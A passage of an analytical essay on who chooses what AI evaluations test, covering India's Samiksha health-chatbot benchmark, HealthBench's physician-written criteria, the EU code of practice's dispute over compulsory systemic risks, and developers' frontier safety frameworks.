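Karya then recruited 15 workers, five each for Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, and asked them to write questions they would put to a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. Each wrote about six questions under each of nine headings, making 270 per language and 810 in all. At 10 rupees a question, wages came to 8,100 rupees, less than $100.

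| Organisations' work | Theme | Researchers' example | A worker's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | Injuries and infections | How do we stop my brother's TB spreading at home? | How do we care for my sister, who has TB and cannot look after herself? |
| High-risk pregnancy | Maternal health | Why shouldn't I eat mango or jackfruit when pregnant? | Can I have a normal delivery after a caesarean six years ago? |
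| Menstrual health | Reproductive health | Can a woman get pregnant during her period? | Do women who wear jeans at night have less chance of having children? |

(Hamna and colleagues print the workers' questions without their themes, so the pairing in the last column is an inference from the wording.)

Many of the workers' questions involve family or money as well as medicine. One worker asked what to do when the elderly women at home say a baby should be breastfed straight after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it. Another wanted to complain about a primary health centre that demanded money for everything. A medical exam would be unlikely to include either question.

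The researchers' examples also influenced what the workers wrote. An example about snakebite led to several questions about rat bites, and the one about mango and jackfruit may have prompted a question about papaya leaves. The example about a brother with tuberculosis may have partly inspired the question about a sister with the disease.

### Questions that real users had asked

Two of the organisations also shared questions that people had sent to their chatbots. The workers translated 260 of these into each language, producing another 780 test items, but the researchers left them all out of the scoring. Many came from the middle of a conversation and made little sense alone. "Tell me about implants", for example, could refer to contraception or teeth. Others mentioned medicines or government schemes that might not carry over to another language or region.

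This was a reasonable decision for a pilot, but it narrowed what the test covered. Hamna and colleagues found that questions written from scratch tended to be less urgent than those people ask in practice. The pilot therefore tested chatbots mostly on questions that someone had composed calmly for pay, and much less on the short, unclear messages of a worried parent. A chatbot could do well on the composed questions and still handle the parent's messages badly. In later rounds the researchers want workers to expand real questions until they make sense on their own, which would keep the subject but probably remove some of the confusion.

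### How people and AI judges rated the answers

The project tested Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, and two models released in 2025: Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Sarvam-M, from the Indian company Sarvam AI. Much stronger models have since appeared, so the results are now more useful for judging the method than for choosing a chatbot.

Twenty-three workers, including 12 who had written questions, rated the answers. They marked each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and recorded a voice note explaining each rating. They also compared answers in pairs and picked the one they preferred. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, also served as judges and did the same tasks.

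On average scores, people and AI judges produced broadly the same order, with Qwen3 first, Sarvam-M close behind and Llama last. The paired comparisons split them. Everyone still put Llama last, but people preferred Qwen3 and GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. The researchers had used Sarvam-M as a judge partly to see whether it would favour its own answers, and it preferred Qwen3. (One caption in the paper has both AI judges favouring Sarvam-M, which contradicts the text.)

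Part of this split may come from the instructions. The researchers told the AI judges to consider clarity, accuracy, completeness and safety, but told the workers to follow their personal preference.

Scores from people and AI judges hardly agreed on individual answers, with a correlation of about 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The two AI judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other. The average scores from people and AI judges could still be in a similar order because errors on single answers partly cancel out over 810 questions.

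Hamna and colleagues conclude that people and AI judges have different ideas of quality. This may be true, but a low correlation can also arise when raters are inconsistent. A standard formula gives the effect:

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of people × reliability of AI judge).

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that would reappear if similar raters repeated the work. Suppose, using invented figures, that it is 0.3 for the workers and 0.6 for an AI judge. The square root of their product is 0.42, and dividing an observed correlation of 0.13 by that would imply an underlying correlation of about 0.31. Hamna and colleagues don't report how much the workers agreed with one another, so nobody can make this correction. Their narrow confidence intervals don't help, because they reflect the number of questions, not the consistency of the raters.

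The AI judges also gave nearly every answer close to full marks, so their scores varied too little for a useful comparison. Either way, an AI judge's score was a very poor guide to what a worker would think of a particular answer. The researchers suggest having AI judges do most of the ranking and sending the riskiest cases to people. But they also found that the AI judges tended to overlook missing information and subtle errors, so the judges may pass the answers that people most need to review.

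### Who decided what

| Step | Who contributed | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and models | The three partners | The three partners |
| Themes | Five organisations, in interviews | Researchers |
| Questions | 15 workers | Workers, after corrections from Karya |
| Scoring criteria | Five organisations, in interviews | Researchers |
| Ratings | 23 workers | Workers |

The workers had the most freedom when writing questions, though Karya's coordinators sent back any that were generic or sounded like a textbook. The organisations had less influence than their early role suggests. They were unpaid, unlike the groups in Berger's inquiry, and could spare only a few hour-long sessions. The researchers plan to pay them in future and let them review the themes, questions and criteria.

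Such a review might have changed the scoring. The organisations had said that a good chatbot should start by asking for details that people often leave out, consider the person's family and social situation, and reassure without giving orders. None of this became a criterion of its own, and the four criteria that remained could apply to a chatbot anywhere. The test also allowed only one question and one answer, so a chatbot that began by asking how long the fever had lasted might have lost marks for completeness.

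Sarin and Bao (2024), in *Democratic Perspectives and Institutional Capture of Crowdsourced Evaluations*, complain that in evaluations described as democratic, people mostly rate or rank answers for quality. Samiksha avoided this in its second phase, when the workers chose what to ask, but avoided it much less in its third.

### Fifteen workers and a billion people

The 15 workers who wrote the questions were between 19 and 36 years old. Eleven were women, all but one had at least an undergraduate education, and all used chatbots regularly. They knew their languages and had experience of hospitals and families, but they can hardly represent everyone in India who might depend on a health chatbot. Care of the elderly was one of the eight themes, yet nobody over 36 wrote a question about it. The researchers' example was about a father who won't stop eating salty snacks, and he might have asked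 a different question.

When only a few people write a test's questions, each of them also has a large influence on it. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) examined SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. One contributor wrote 117 of its 128 questions about Colombia, all asking when a municipality was founded, so the total overstated how well the test covered the country. Those 117 questions made up 2.7% of the benchmark. In Samiksha, the average worker wrote 6.7% of all the questions and a fifth of those in their language. Fixed themes and Karya's reviews prevented anything as lopsided as the Colombian questions, but one person's habits could still affect the test considerably.

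Zahra and colleagues also sampled 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers. English accounted for 76.3% of the prompts, compared with about 26% of internet users worldwide, and only one conversation was in Hindi. These counts are more convincing than the paper's scores for cultural bias, because on two of the six scales the coders agreed less often than they would have by chance.

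In *Who is the public?* (2026), Jessica Dai distinguishes three groups that evaluators treat as "the public". The first is a product's users, whose conversations show what they actually ask but seldom why they ask it or what happens next. The second is people who take part in a study or poll. Researchers can ask them more detailed questions, but the setting is less natural and the pay affects who volunteers. The third is anyone who wants to report a problem. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting such reports over time.

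Samiksha's workers belonged to the second group, although they were also users. The chatbot logs came from the first group, and when the researchers dropped the logs, they gave up natural questions for ones they could control. The project had no channel for reports from the third group. Such a channel might have caught harms that appear weeks after someone follows a chatbot's advice, but only if the person connected the harm to the advice and knew where to report it.

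All three groups can miss people who never use the chatbot. If a health worker consults a chatbot about a patient, the health worker is the user, but the patient bears most of the risk. The organisations said that community health workers liked concise answers, while patients and carers preferred longer, more reassuring ones. The organisations' representatives insisted that their own views could not replace those of actual users.

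### A benchmark drawn up by doctors

By contrast, doctors decided most of what OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) covers. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 scoring criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The physicians came from 60 countries and 26 specialties, but a language model generated most of the conversations, as *Medmarks* (2026) reports. The conversations fall under seven themes, the largest being global health (1,098 conversations) and responding under uncertainty (1,070).

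Each criterion adds points for something a good answer should contain or subtracts them for an error. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. Suppose, in an invented case about a feverish child, that an answer can earn 10 points for advising urgent care, 6 for asking the child's age and 4 for plain language, and lose 8 for recommending aspirin. An answer that advises urgent care in plain language but recommends aspirin scores

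(10 + 4 − 8) / 20 = 30%.

This is much more specific than Samiksha's four criteria, and an answer that makes a dangerous recommendation loses points even if it is well written. But *GAPS* (2025) objects that the physicians who chose HealthBench's points gave no transparent reason for weighting one item above another.

Doctors also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements and found that doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They agreed in the other 77.5%, but doctors passed answers 77% of the time, and two doctors passing answers at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Systematic differences between strict and lenient doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Disagreement was considerably more likely when the question lacked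 context or was ambiguous, but no more likely when the medicine was uncertain. This supports the Indian organisations' advice that a chatbot should ask for missing details first.

Doctors from many countries wrote HealthBench's scoring criteria, but the criteria do not work everywhere. Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, had an AI model check HealthBench against Japanese medicine. The model classified 82.1% of the conversations as usable in Japan unchanged, but the scoring criteria for only 39.1%. People in different countries have similar health complaints, but the right advice depends on local medicines, guidelines and emergency numbers.

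For a follow-up, an AI model adapted 79 of the conversations and their criteria to Japan, and physicians then revised and reviewed the drafts. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) compared this version with a plain machine translation on 18 models. The models ranked in roughly the same order on both, but 17.7% of the verdicts flipped on the criteria whose wording differed, compared with 7.3% when the same answers were graded twice. A developer who looked only at the ranking would have concluded that translation was good enough, even though the translated test penalised some answers that were correct in Japan.

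### Can lay raters judge medical accuracy?

Samiksha's workers could tell whether an answer was clear, but they might not notice a wrong dose. They said accuracy was hard to judge, even though the researchers had asked only for a general impression.

Hamna and colleagues give two reasons for not writing reference answers to check the chatbots' responses against. Experts' time is expensive, and lay workers could not write the answers in their place. The questions were also open-ended and depended on people's circumstances, so a single correct answer might bring back the institutional bias that the project was meant to avoid.

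The first reason is fair for a pilot. The second applies to some questions but not others. There is no single right way to leave a gynaecologist who tells your mother everything, but whether a woman can get pregnant during her period has a correct answer, and a chatbot that gets it wrong can do harm. One worker asked how to control diabetes without taking medicine. A friendly, fluent answer that left out the danger of stopping insulin might have scored well on all four of Samiksha's criteria. HealthBench shows that testers can check for such dangers without prescribing a single answer, by listing what every acceptable answer must include or avoid.

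Experts would not always side with the doctors, either. The World Health Organization recommends starting breastfeeding within an hour of birth, so the elderly women were usually right on that question. A rater who simply trusted hospitals could have marked down a correct answer.

Accuracy is also not enough. CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives the example of a woman who asks, in a mixture of Hindi and English, how to stay safe from a violent husband without sending him to jail. The chatbot replies in English with the relevant section of the law. The information is correct but doesn't address her wish to keep him out of jail. An Indian counsellor would probably notice this sooner than a benchmark designer in California, though a criterion like HealthBench's could also catch it if somebody thought to write one.

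Lay people could therefore write questions and judge whether an answer is usable, while local clinicians check for dangerous errors. Hamna and colleagues accept that experts need separate criteria for accuracy and safety. A larger version of Samiksha has moved partly in this direction, with experts reviewing a sample of the ratings. CIP reports that the workers' assessments matched expert judgement but gives no figures for this. It counts more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and six fields, while Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) gives over 20,000 questions and four fields.

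In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Kenyan researchers Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) tested models and clinicians on 507 cases from Kenyan primary care. Panels of physicians rated the answers for accuracy, safety and suitability for the local setting, without knowing whether a model or a clinician had written them. This method checks for answers that follow foreign guidelines or give wrong doses, but patients did not do any of the rating.

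### When a majority outvotes the people at risk

Samiksha averaged its workers' scores, and many other projects take a majority vote. Both methods work well if raters differ only by chance, but badly if one group regularly sees a harm that others don't.

Two studies offer evidence that groups differ in this way. Hamna and colleagues cite a study by Hall and colleagues in which people living outside a region were more likely than locals to accept stereotyped depictions of it as representative. PRISM, a survey of 1,500 people, found that groups differed in how they thought AI should behave. Neither study measured medical harm, so they don't show how large the differences would be for health advice. But women who have had a dangerous pregnancy, for example, may well recognise bad pregnancy advice that other raters would find reassuring.

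Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of such women would call an answer harmful, compared with 10% of everyone else, and that they make up one in five raters. A panel of five with one such woman on it would label the answer harmful by majority vote only about 4% of the time. Adding raters in the same proportions would make that label even less likely, because only 24% of raters overall would call the answer harmful.

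The remedy is to keep each person's rating and enough information about their background to compare groups. CALMA credits Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and colleagues with arguing for this in 2021. Testers could then report, for example, that 80% of one group objected to an answer, and somebody would have to decide openly whether that was enough to fail it. The method needs enough raters from each group, and Samiksha had 23 in total across three languages.

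Samiksha's voice notes could help with small groups, because one good explanation can reveal a harm that an average would miss. But rating three models' answers to 810 questions on four criteria produces at least 9,720 notes. Few teams could listen to them all, and many would be tempted to have an AI model summarise them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites research by Zhu and colleagues in which AI-written summaries systematically under-represented minority views.

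## The EU code of practice: a dispute over which risks must be tested

Since August 2025, developers of the most capable AI models have had a legal duty in the European Union to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of those models. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk in one long sentence and leaves the list of risks to a voluntary code of practice. Nine independent experts wrote the part of the code containing the list, and about 1,000 people and organisations took part in the wider drafting process. Between the first and third drafts, the drafters cut the number of risks that every developer had to assess from six to four by merging two of them and taking large-scale discrimination off the compulsory list.

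### What the law asks for

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) calculations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also put a model in this category if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

Under the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the models.

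A developer could not tell from this whether to test for, say, racist answers. The Act therefore provided for a code of practice that would identify the types of systemic risk. Companies that sign the code can show more easily that they comply with the Act, though according to the code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Other companies must still show that they comply in some other way.

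The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, had doubts about putting the list in the code. In a note in the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), it pointed out that systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every developer, including those that don't sign the code, and suggested that the list might belong in official guidelines instead. The list stayed in the code, which companies could refuse to sign.

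### Who took part

The AI Office appointed the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interest in the outcome. Three chairs and six vice-chairs wrote the chapter on safety and security. The three chairs were Matthias Samwald, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

Companies, academics and civil society organisations joined four working groups and commented on the drafts. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

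Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025), Torchio and Goodger cite a report in which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory called industry's access privileged. They add that experts in the working groups noticed the Commission becoming less open around the third draft. Civil society participants also had at least one workshop, in March 2025. But when the final code came out that July, several members of the European Parliament complained that nobody had consulted Parliament on significant late changes, while most developers had reportedly received the full text in advance, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

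Drafters have good reason to meet developers separately, because developers know which tests are feasible and might not discuss their models' weaknesses in front of competitors and critics. But these reasons don't seem to require showing developers the final text before showing it to the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act.

### From six risks to four

This table shows how the list changed across the drafts. "Conditional" means that a developer must fully assess a risk only if it concludes that the risk meets the definition of systemic risk.

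| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
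| AI that automates AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Conditional | Conditional |
| Privacy | Optional | Developers must consider it | Conditional | Conditional |
| Child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Undecided | Developers must consider them | Conditional | Conditional |

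Published accounts disagree about when discrimination was removed from the compulsory list. Torchio and Goodger say that the second draft made it optional. In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (2025), Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris correctly say that the third draft did. Under the European Commission's second draft, developers still commit to treating "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as a systemic risk, such as the widespread use of a model in automated decisions that discriminate against large numbers of people. The mistake is understandable because the second draft introduced a separate group of "additional risks for consideration", which included most of the other risks to fundamental rights.

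The campaign against the third draft also overstated the change. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, an open letter from digital rights groups and academics, objected to the "downgrading" of child sexual abuse material and intimate images along with fundamental rights. Neither kind of image had ever been on the compulsory list. The European Commission's first draft had only asked participants how the code should deal with them.

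The third draft still required developers to select any other systemic risk they could reasonably foresee if it was specific to their model's high-impact capabilities, so the risks on the new list were not simply optional. But each developer would judge whether a risk met that condition for its own model, and the list's title, "other types of risks for potential consideration", did not suggest much urgency.

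### What the final code requires

The final text is Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Before releasing a model, a developer identifies its systemic risks in these steps:

1. It compiles a list of risks that could come from the model and be systemic. The list must be based on five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The developer must draw on the code's examples, which include discrimination, privacy, mental health, the environment, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. It must also take account of past incidents and anything relevant that the AI Office has told it.
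2. It analyses the nature and sources of these risks. A systemic risk has three "essential characteristics", taken from the Act: it is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and its impact can spread at scale.
3. It decides which of the listed risks are systemic.
4. It adds the four compulsory risks, whatever it decided in the third step.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the first step as identifying "potential systemic risks". Because these risks are only potential, a developer must consider discrimination but can drop it at the third step if it concludes that discrimination is not specific to its model's high-impact capabilities. The developer must then report to the AI Office how it identified its risks, but the code does not expressly require it to give a reason for each risk it rejected.

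If the developer decides that discrimination is a systemic risk, most of the requirements are the same as for biological weapons. The developer must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, run state-of-the-art tests, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and keep monitoring the model after release. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. These evaluators are only required to test for risks on the developer's list, so they don't have to test for a risk that the developer rejects in the third step.

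For the four compulsory risks, a developer must define measurable "tiers" of capability and say what protections each tier requires. The third draft's example of a tier for cyber offence is a model that can completely automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation. For any other risk that the developer accepts as systemic, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This is reasonable for discrimination, since a model doesn't usually become discriminatory by acquiring a new skill, but it also gives the developer more freedom to choose a lenient standard.

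The final code still distinguishes between systemic risks, both when developers draw up the list of risks and when they decide what level of risk is acceptable, although Torchio and Goodger praise it for no longer doing so.

### Must the risk come from high-impact capabilities?

The drafters said they shortened the list because they wanted it to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities and thought other laws dealt better with some of the risks they had removed, though they still called those risks serious.

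The wording of the Act strongly supports their first reason. The definition begins with "a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities", and a harm that any small chatbot could cause just as easily does not obviously fit. In a statement reprinted with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs call this requirement the core of the definition. They wrote the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, and asked the Commission to state clearly that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

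The politicians who had negotiated the Act disagreed. In March 2025 they wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, that nobody had intended to make the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the politicians argued that such risks can also arise simply because very many people use a model. Caroli had helped write the Act as a parliamentary adviser, so the dispute was partly between people who drafted the Act and people who drafted the code, over what the Act was meant to require.

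The critics' best evidence is Recital 110, part of the Act's introductory text, which lists harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy as possible systemic risks. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they cannot override its articles. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues say that the negotiators took this recital almost entirely from an international code of conduct for advanced AI, agreed in the G7's Hiroshima process. That could explain why the examples, which were not written for the Act's definition of systemic risk, fit it so poorly.

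The rules for classifying models also support the critics' argument. The Commission can designate a model because of its impact, even if it falls below the computing threshold. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues use the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If the Commission designated R1 because so many people used it, DeepSeek could still avoid assessing bias by saying that it was not specific to R1's high-impact capabilities. It would be strange to regulate a model because of its reach and then let the developer ignore a harm that its reach makes worse.

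The Act defines "high-impact" capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a capability that is exceptional this year may be ordinary in two years. If small free models become able to plan cyberattacks, a strict reader could argue that the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models, even though it would be more widespread. The drafters avoided this problem for cyber offence by naming it as a compulsory risk, but they did not do the same for discrimination.

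Discrimination might even meet the drafters' own criterion. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites research in which larger language models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against people who used it. These findings don't prove that the latest models are worse than smaller ones, but a developer can't dismiss the possibility without testing.

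The drafters had apparently thought so too. The second draft lists the considerations they used to choose the compulsory risks, the first being that a risk should be specific to high-impact capabilities, and discrimination was among the risks they chose. The Act did not change in the three months before the third draft, so the drafters must have applied that condition more strictly or changed their minds about the evidence. They did not explain which in their notes.

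The drafters argue that each risk must be connected to high-impact capabilities, and the wording alone favors their reading. But discrimination may still have such a connection, so they could have kept it on the list under their own interpretation. Only the EU's courts can give a binding answer.

### Who is better placed to test for discrimination?

The drafters' second reason was that the risks they had removed were better addressed by other parts of the AI Act and by the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets. Many of these rules apply to "downstream" companies, which build products on somebody else's model. O'Neil said an auditor must know who will use a system, on whom and for what decision. A company that sells hiring software knows this about its product, but the developer of the underlying model may know none of it.

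CDT went through these laws and found gaps in each:

- The AI Act's main duties on fundamental rights apply to "high-risk" products, and many products built on a general-purpose model are not in that category. Even for those that are, the duty to manage risks covers only what the downstream company can fix by designing its product differently or by giving its customers better technical information.
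- Data protection law applies to some models and not others, depending on a case-by-case assessment of whether they contain personal data.
- The law on online platforms requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The law on digital markets applies to a few designated companies and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

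The drafters were also relying on duties for high-risk products that were not yet in force. Still, discrimination is already illegal in many settings, while hardly any law deals with losing control of an AI system. That is a fair reason to give the code's limited space to loss of control, as long as somebody tests for discrimination.

A downstream company may be unable to detect bias in the model it uses, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 employers screen CVs with products built on the same model, which passes 50% of men and 46% of equally qualified women. An employer with 200 applicants of each sex would expect 100 men and 92 women to pass. If the model were perfectly fair, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. The impact ratio is 0.46/0.50 = 0.92, well above the threshold of 0.8 that HireVue used. No single employer would have much reason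 to worry, but across all 1,000 employers, 8,000 women would miss out on an interview because of the bias.

The model's developer could run 10,000 test CVs for each sex, enough that a gap of 400 passes would be more than five times what chance normally produces. Downstream companies could run the same test, but hundreds of them would have to repeat it, and most could not retrain the model if they found a problem. CDT points out that the draft code did not require the developer to tell downstream companies how it had looked for bias in its training data.

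The developer's test has a weakness too, because a model that treats men and women alike under one set of instructions may not do so under an employer's instructions. It makes sense for the developer to look for general patterns of bias and for downstream companies to check their own products. Indeed, the second draft had said that a compulsory risk should be one that developers can meaningfully assess, and it listed discrimination as one.

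Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues note that some popular image generators were trained on data containing sexual images of children, and that usually only the developer can search and clean that data. But the code could not have solved this problem on its own, because many image generators are trained with far less computing power than the Act's threshold. Their developers have no duty to assess systemic risks unless the Commission designates their models.

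### What the developers wanted

Few developers publicly argued that discrimination should be removed from the list. Their trade associations complained more broadly that the code went beyond the Act. The final version simplified the safety rules, but Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said in a press release quoted by IAPP that the code was still too prescriptive and would put signatories at a disadvantage. Torchio and Goodger report that companies, especially foreign ones, strongly opposed strict measures on risk and repeatedly said they might not sign. The US government also pressed the Commission.

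There is a reasonable case for limiting the compulsory risks. Each additional one requires tests, staff and outside evaluators, and a company that must assess every risk may not assess any of them well. AILuminate's makers had to set limits too, but they were designing one test, while the code determines which risks the developers of the most powerful models must examine at all.

The companies may have influenced the list without asking for any particular change. According to the CDT letter, the chairs said in a published explanation that they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by using a kind of safety framework that many companies already had. The letter objects that only one of the frameworks the chairs cited made a serious attempt to cover human rights and child abuse material. Developers' own lists concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a code modelled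 on them was likely to do the same.

The panel of 272 experts also ranked weapons and cyberattacks near the top, which supports two of the compulsory risks. But it ranked the centralisation of power almost as high, which the code lists only as one of the examples for developers to consider in the first step.

### Which comments changed the text?

The third draft includes notes explaining its changes, several of which the drafters attribute to feedback. They restored the name "loss of control", after changing it to "loss of human oversight", because participants found the original clearer. They stopped requiring risk tiers for anything outside the compulsory list. They also asked developers to forecast when models would gain dangerous capabilities, and no longer asked them to forecast when the resulting harm would occur, because people had said that harm is harder to predict.

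The notes attribute these changes to "stakeholders", without specifying whether they were companies, academics or campaigners, but don't attribute the removal of discrimination to feedback. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues blame corporate pressure, and mention someone at the March workshop who said Europe had to ask less of AI companies or miss out on innovation. Pressure is a plausible explanation, but one remark doesn't prove it, and the drafters could have made their legal argument even if no company had complained.

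The code's drafters received 1,117 written submissions in three rounds, but a participant who read every draft would not know whose arguments had succeeded. Berger's 1974 rulings were much more useful in this respect, because readers can still check who persuaded him.

The protests of March 2025 probably had an effect, since changes in the final code closely match the objections. The phrase "for potential consideration" is gone, and fundamental rights are among the five types of risk that every developer must begin with. Samwald and colleagues also added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of risk. Brando Benifei, who had led the negotiations for Parliament, told IAPP that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, but he also signed the complaint that late changes had weakened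 the rules on assessing risk.

The protesters did not get discrimination back onto the compulsory list, and the condition about high-impact capabilities became an "essential characteristic" of every systemic risk. The protesters did improve the procedure for considering their concerns, but developers still decided the result.

For most participants, this was consultation on Arnstein's ladder. The chairs controlled the drafting, and the Commission, which had appointed them, could decline to approve the code. The large developers had more power than the other participants because a voluntary code without Google, OpenAI or Anthropic would have been an embarrassment. Their threat not to sign therefore worked rather like a veto. The CDT letter warned that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to reduce the code's demands and win as many signatures as possible. No campaign group could make a comparable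 threat, because its signature was not needed.

The people who might suffer discrimination were even less involved in the decision. The letter came from organisations of professional advocates, including ARTICLE 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's charity 5Rights. Similar groups spoke for job applicants in the HireVue audit. The final code does mention surveys of lay people and "community consultations", but only as one of eight ways a developer can gather background information. The others include web searches and literature reviews, which are much cheaper.

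### After the code came into use

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta refused to sign, but it still has to comply with the Act and must find its own way of showing that it does.

The AI Office gave signatories a year's grace for models released after 2 August 2025 and promised them more lenient treatment in later proceedings. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. A developer that wrongly leaves a systemic risk off its list can now face a penalty under the Act, whether or not it signed the code. To use that power well, the AI Office needs people who can judge a developer's reasoning about a risk it never tested. The chairs recommended 100 staff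 for the unit responsible for AI safety, and warned that the office was already so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier.

Signatories have also gained a regular channel to the regulator. In January 2026 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others held the first meeting of a task force led by the AI Office to coordinate guidance, technical developments and research, as Bertuzzi reports in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (2026). The task force is for companies that signed the code, so campaigners will need another way to influence the guidance on which risks count as systemic.

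Torchio and Goodger want the next review of the code, due by 2027, to add discrimination to the appendix on systemic risks. The appendix already includes it as an example of what developers must consider and as a tendency that can give rise to systemic risk. A more useful amendment would make discrimination the fifth compulsory risk, or at least require developers to give the AI Office a written reason whenever they reject one of the code's examples. The second option would not settle the legal dispute, but it would let the AI Office compare different companies' reasons for leaving out the same risk.

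The AI Office can also pay for tests itself. In 2025 the Commission announced contracts worth about €9 million for outside specialists to help it assess models. One contract covered each of the four compulsory risks, a fifth covered "sociotechnical" risks and a sixth covered software to test AI agents. The fifth is broad enough to include discrimination. If a contractor found that a leading model rejected women's CVs more often than men's, the AI Office could pass the result to the developer, which would have to consider it when compiling its list. The developer could still answer that smaller models do the same, and the AI Office would then have to decide whether that justified leaving the bias out.

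## Frontier models: risks chosen by developers, governments and evaluators

The largest AI developers had already drawn up their own lists of risks, similar to the EU's four compulsory ones. Each publishes a safety framework, which names the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the protections it will add if a model has such a capability.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them while OpenAI is still developing it.

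OpenAI says it chose the three by requiring a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Racial bias in hiring is plausible and measurable, but it would probably fail at least two of the other conditions, because it was common before AI, it builds up slowly, and courts can compensate its victims. OpenAI used to track persuasion too, but it dropped that category in this version and said it would address persuasion through its rules for models and users.

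Most frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as Silva points out in *Whose Safety?* (2026), with NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions on discrimination:

| Developer and version | What triggers tests and safeguards | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Absent |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned models | Absent |
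| Anthropic, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated research, sabotage by AI systems | Absent |
| NVIDIA, 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | An independent ethics committee must review the model |
| Cohere, February 2025 | Malicious use, harm in ordinary use | Counts as harm in ordinary use |

The first three frameworks also have no threshold for invasion of privacy or damage to users' mental health.

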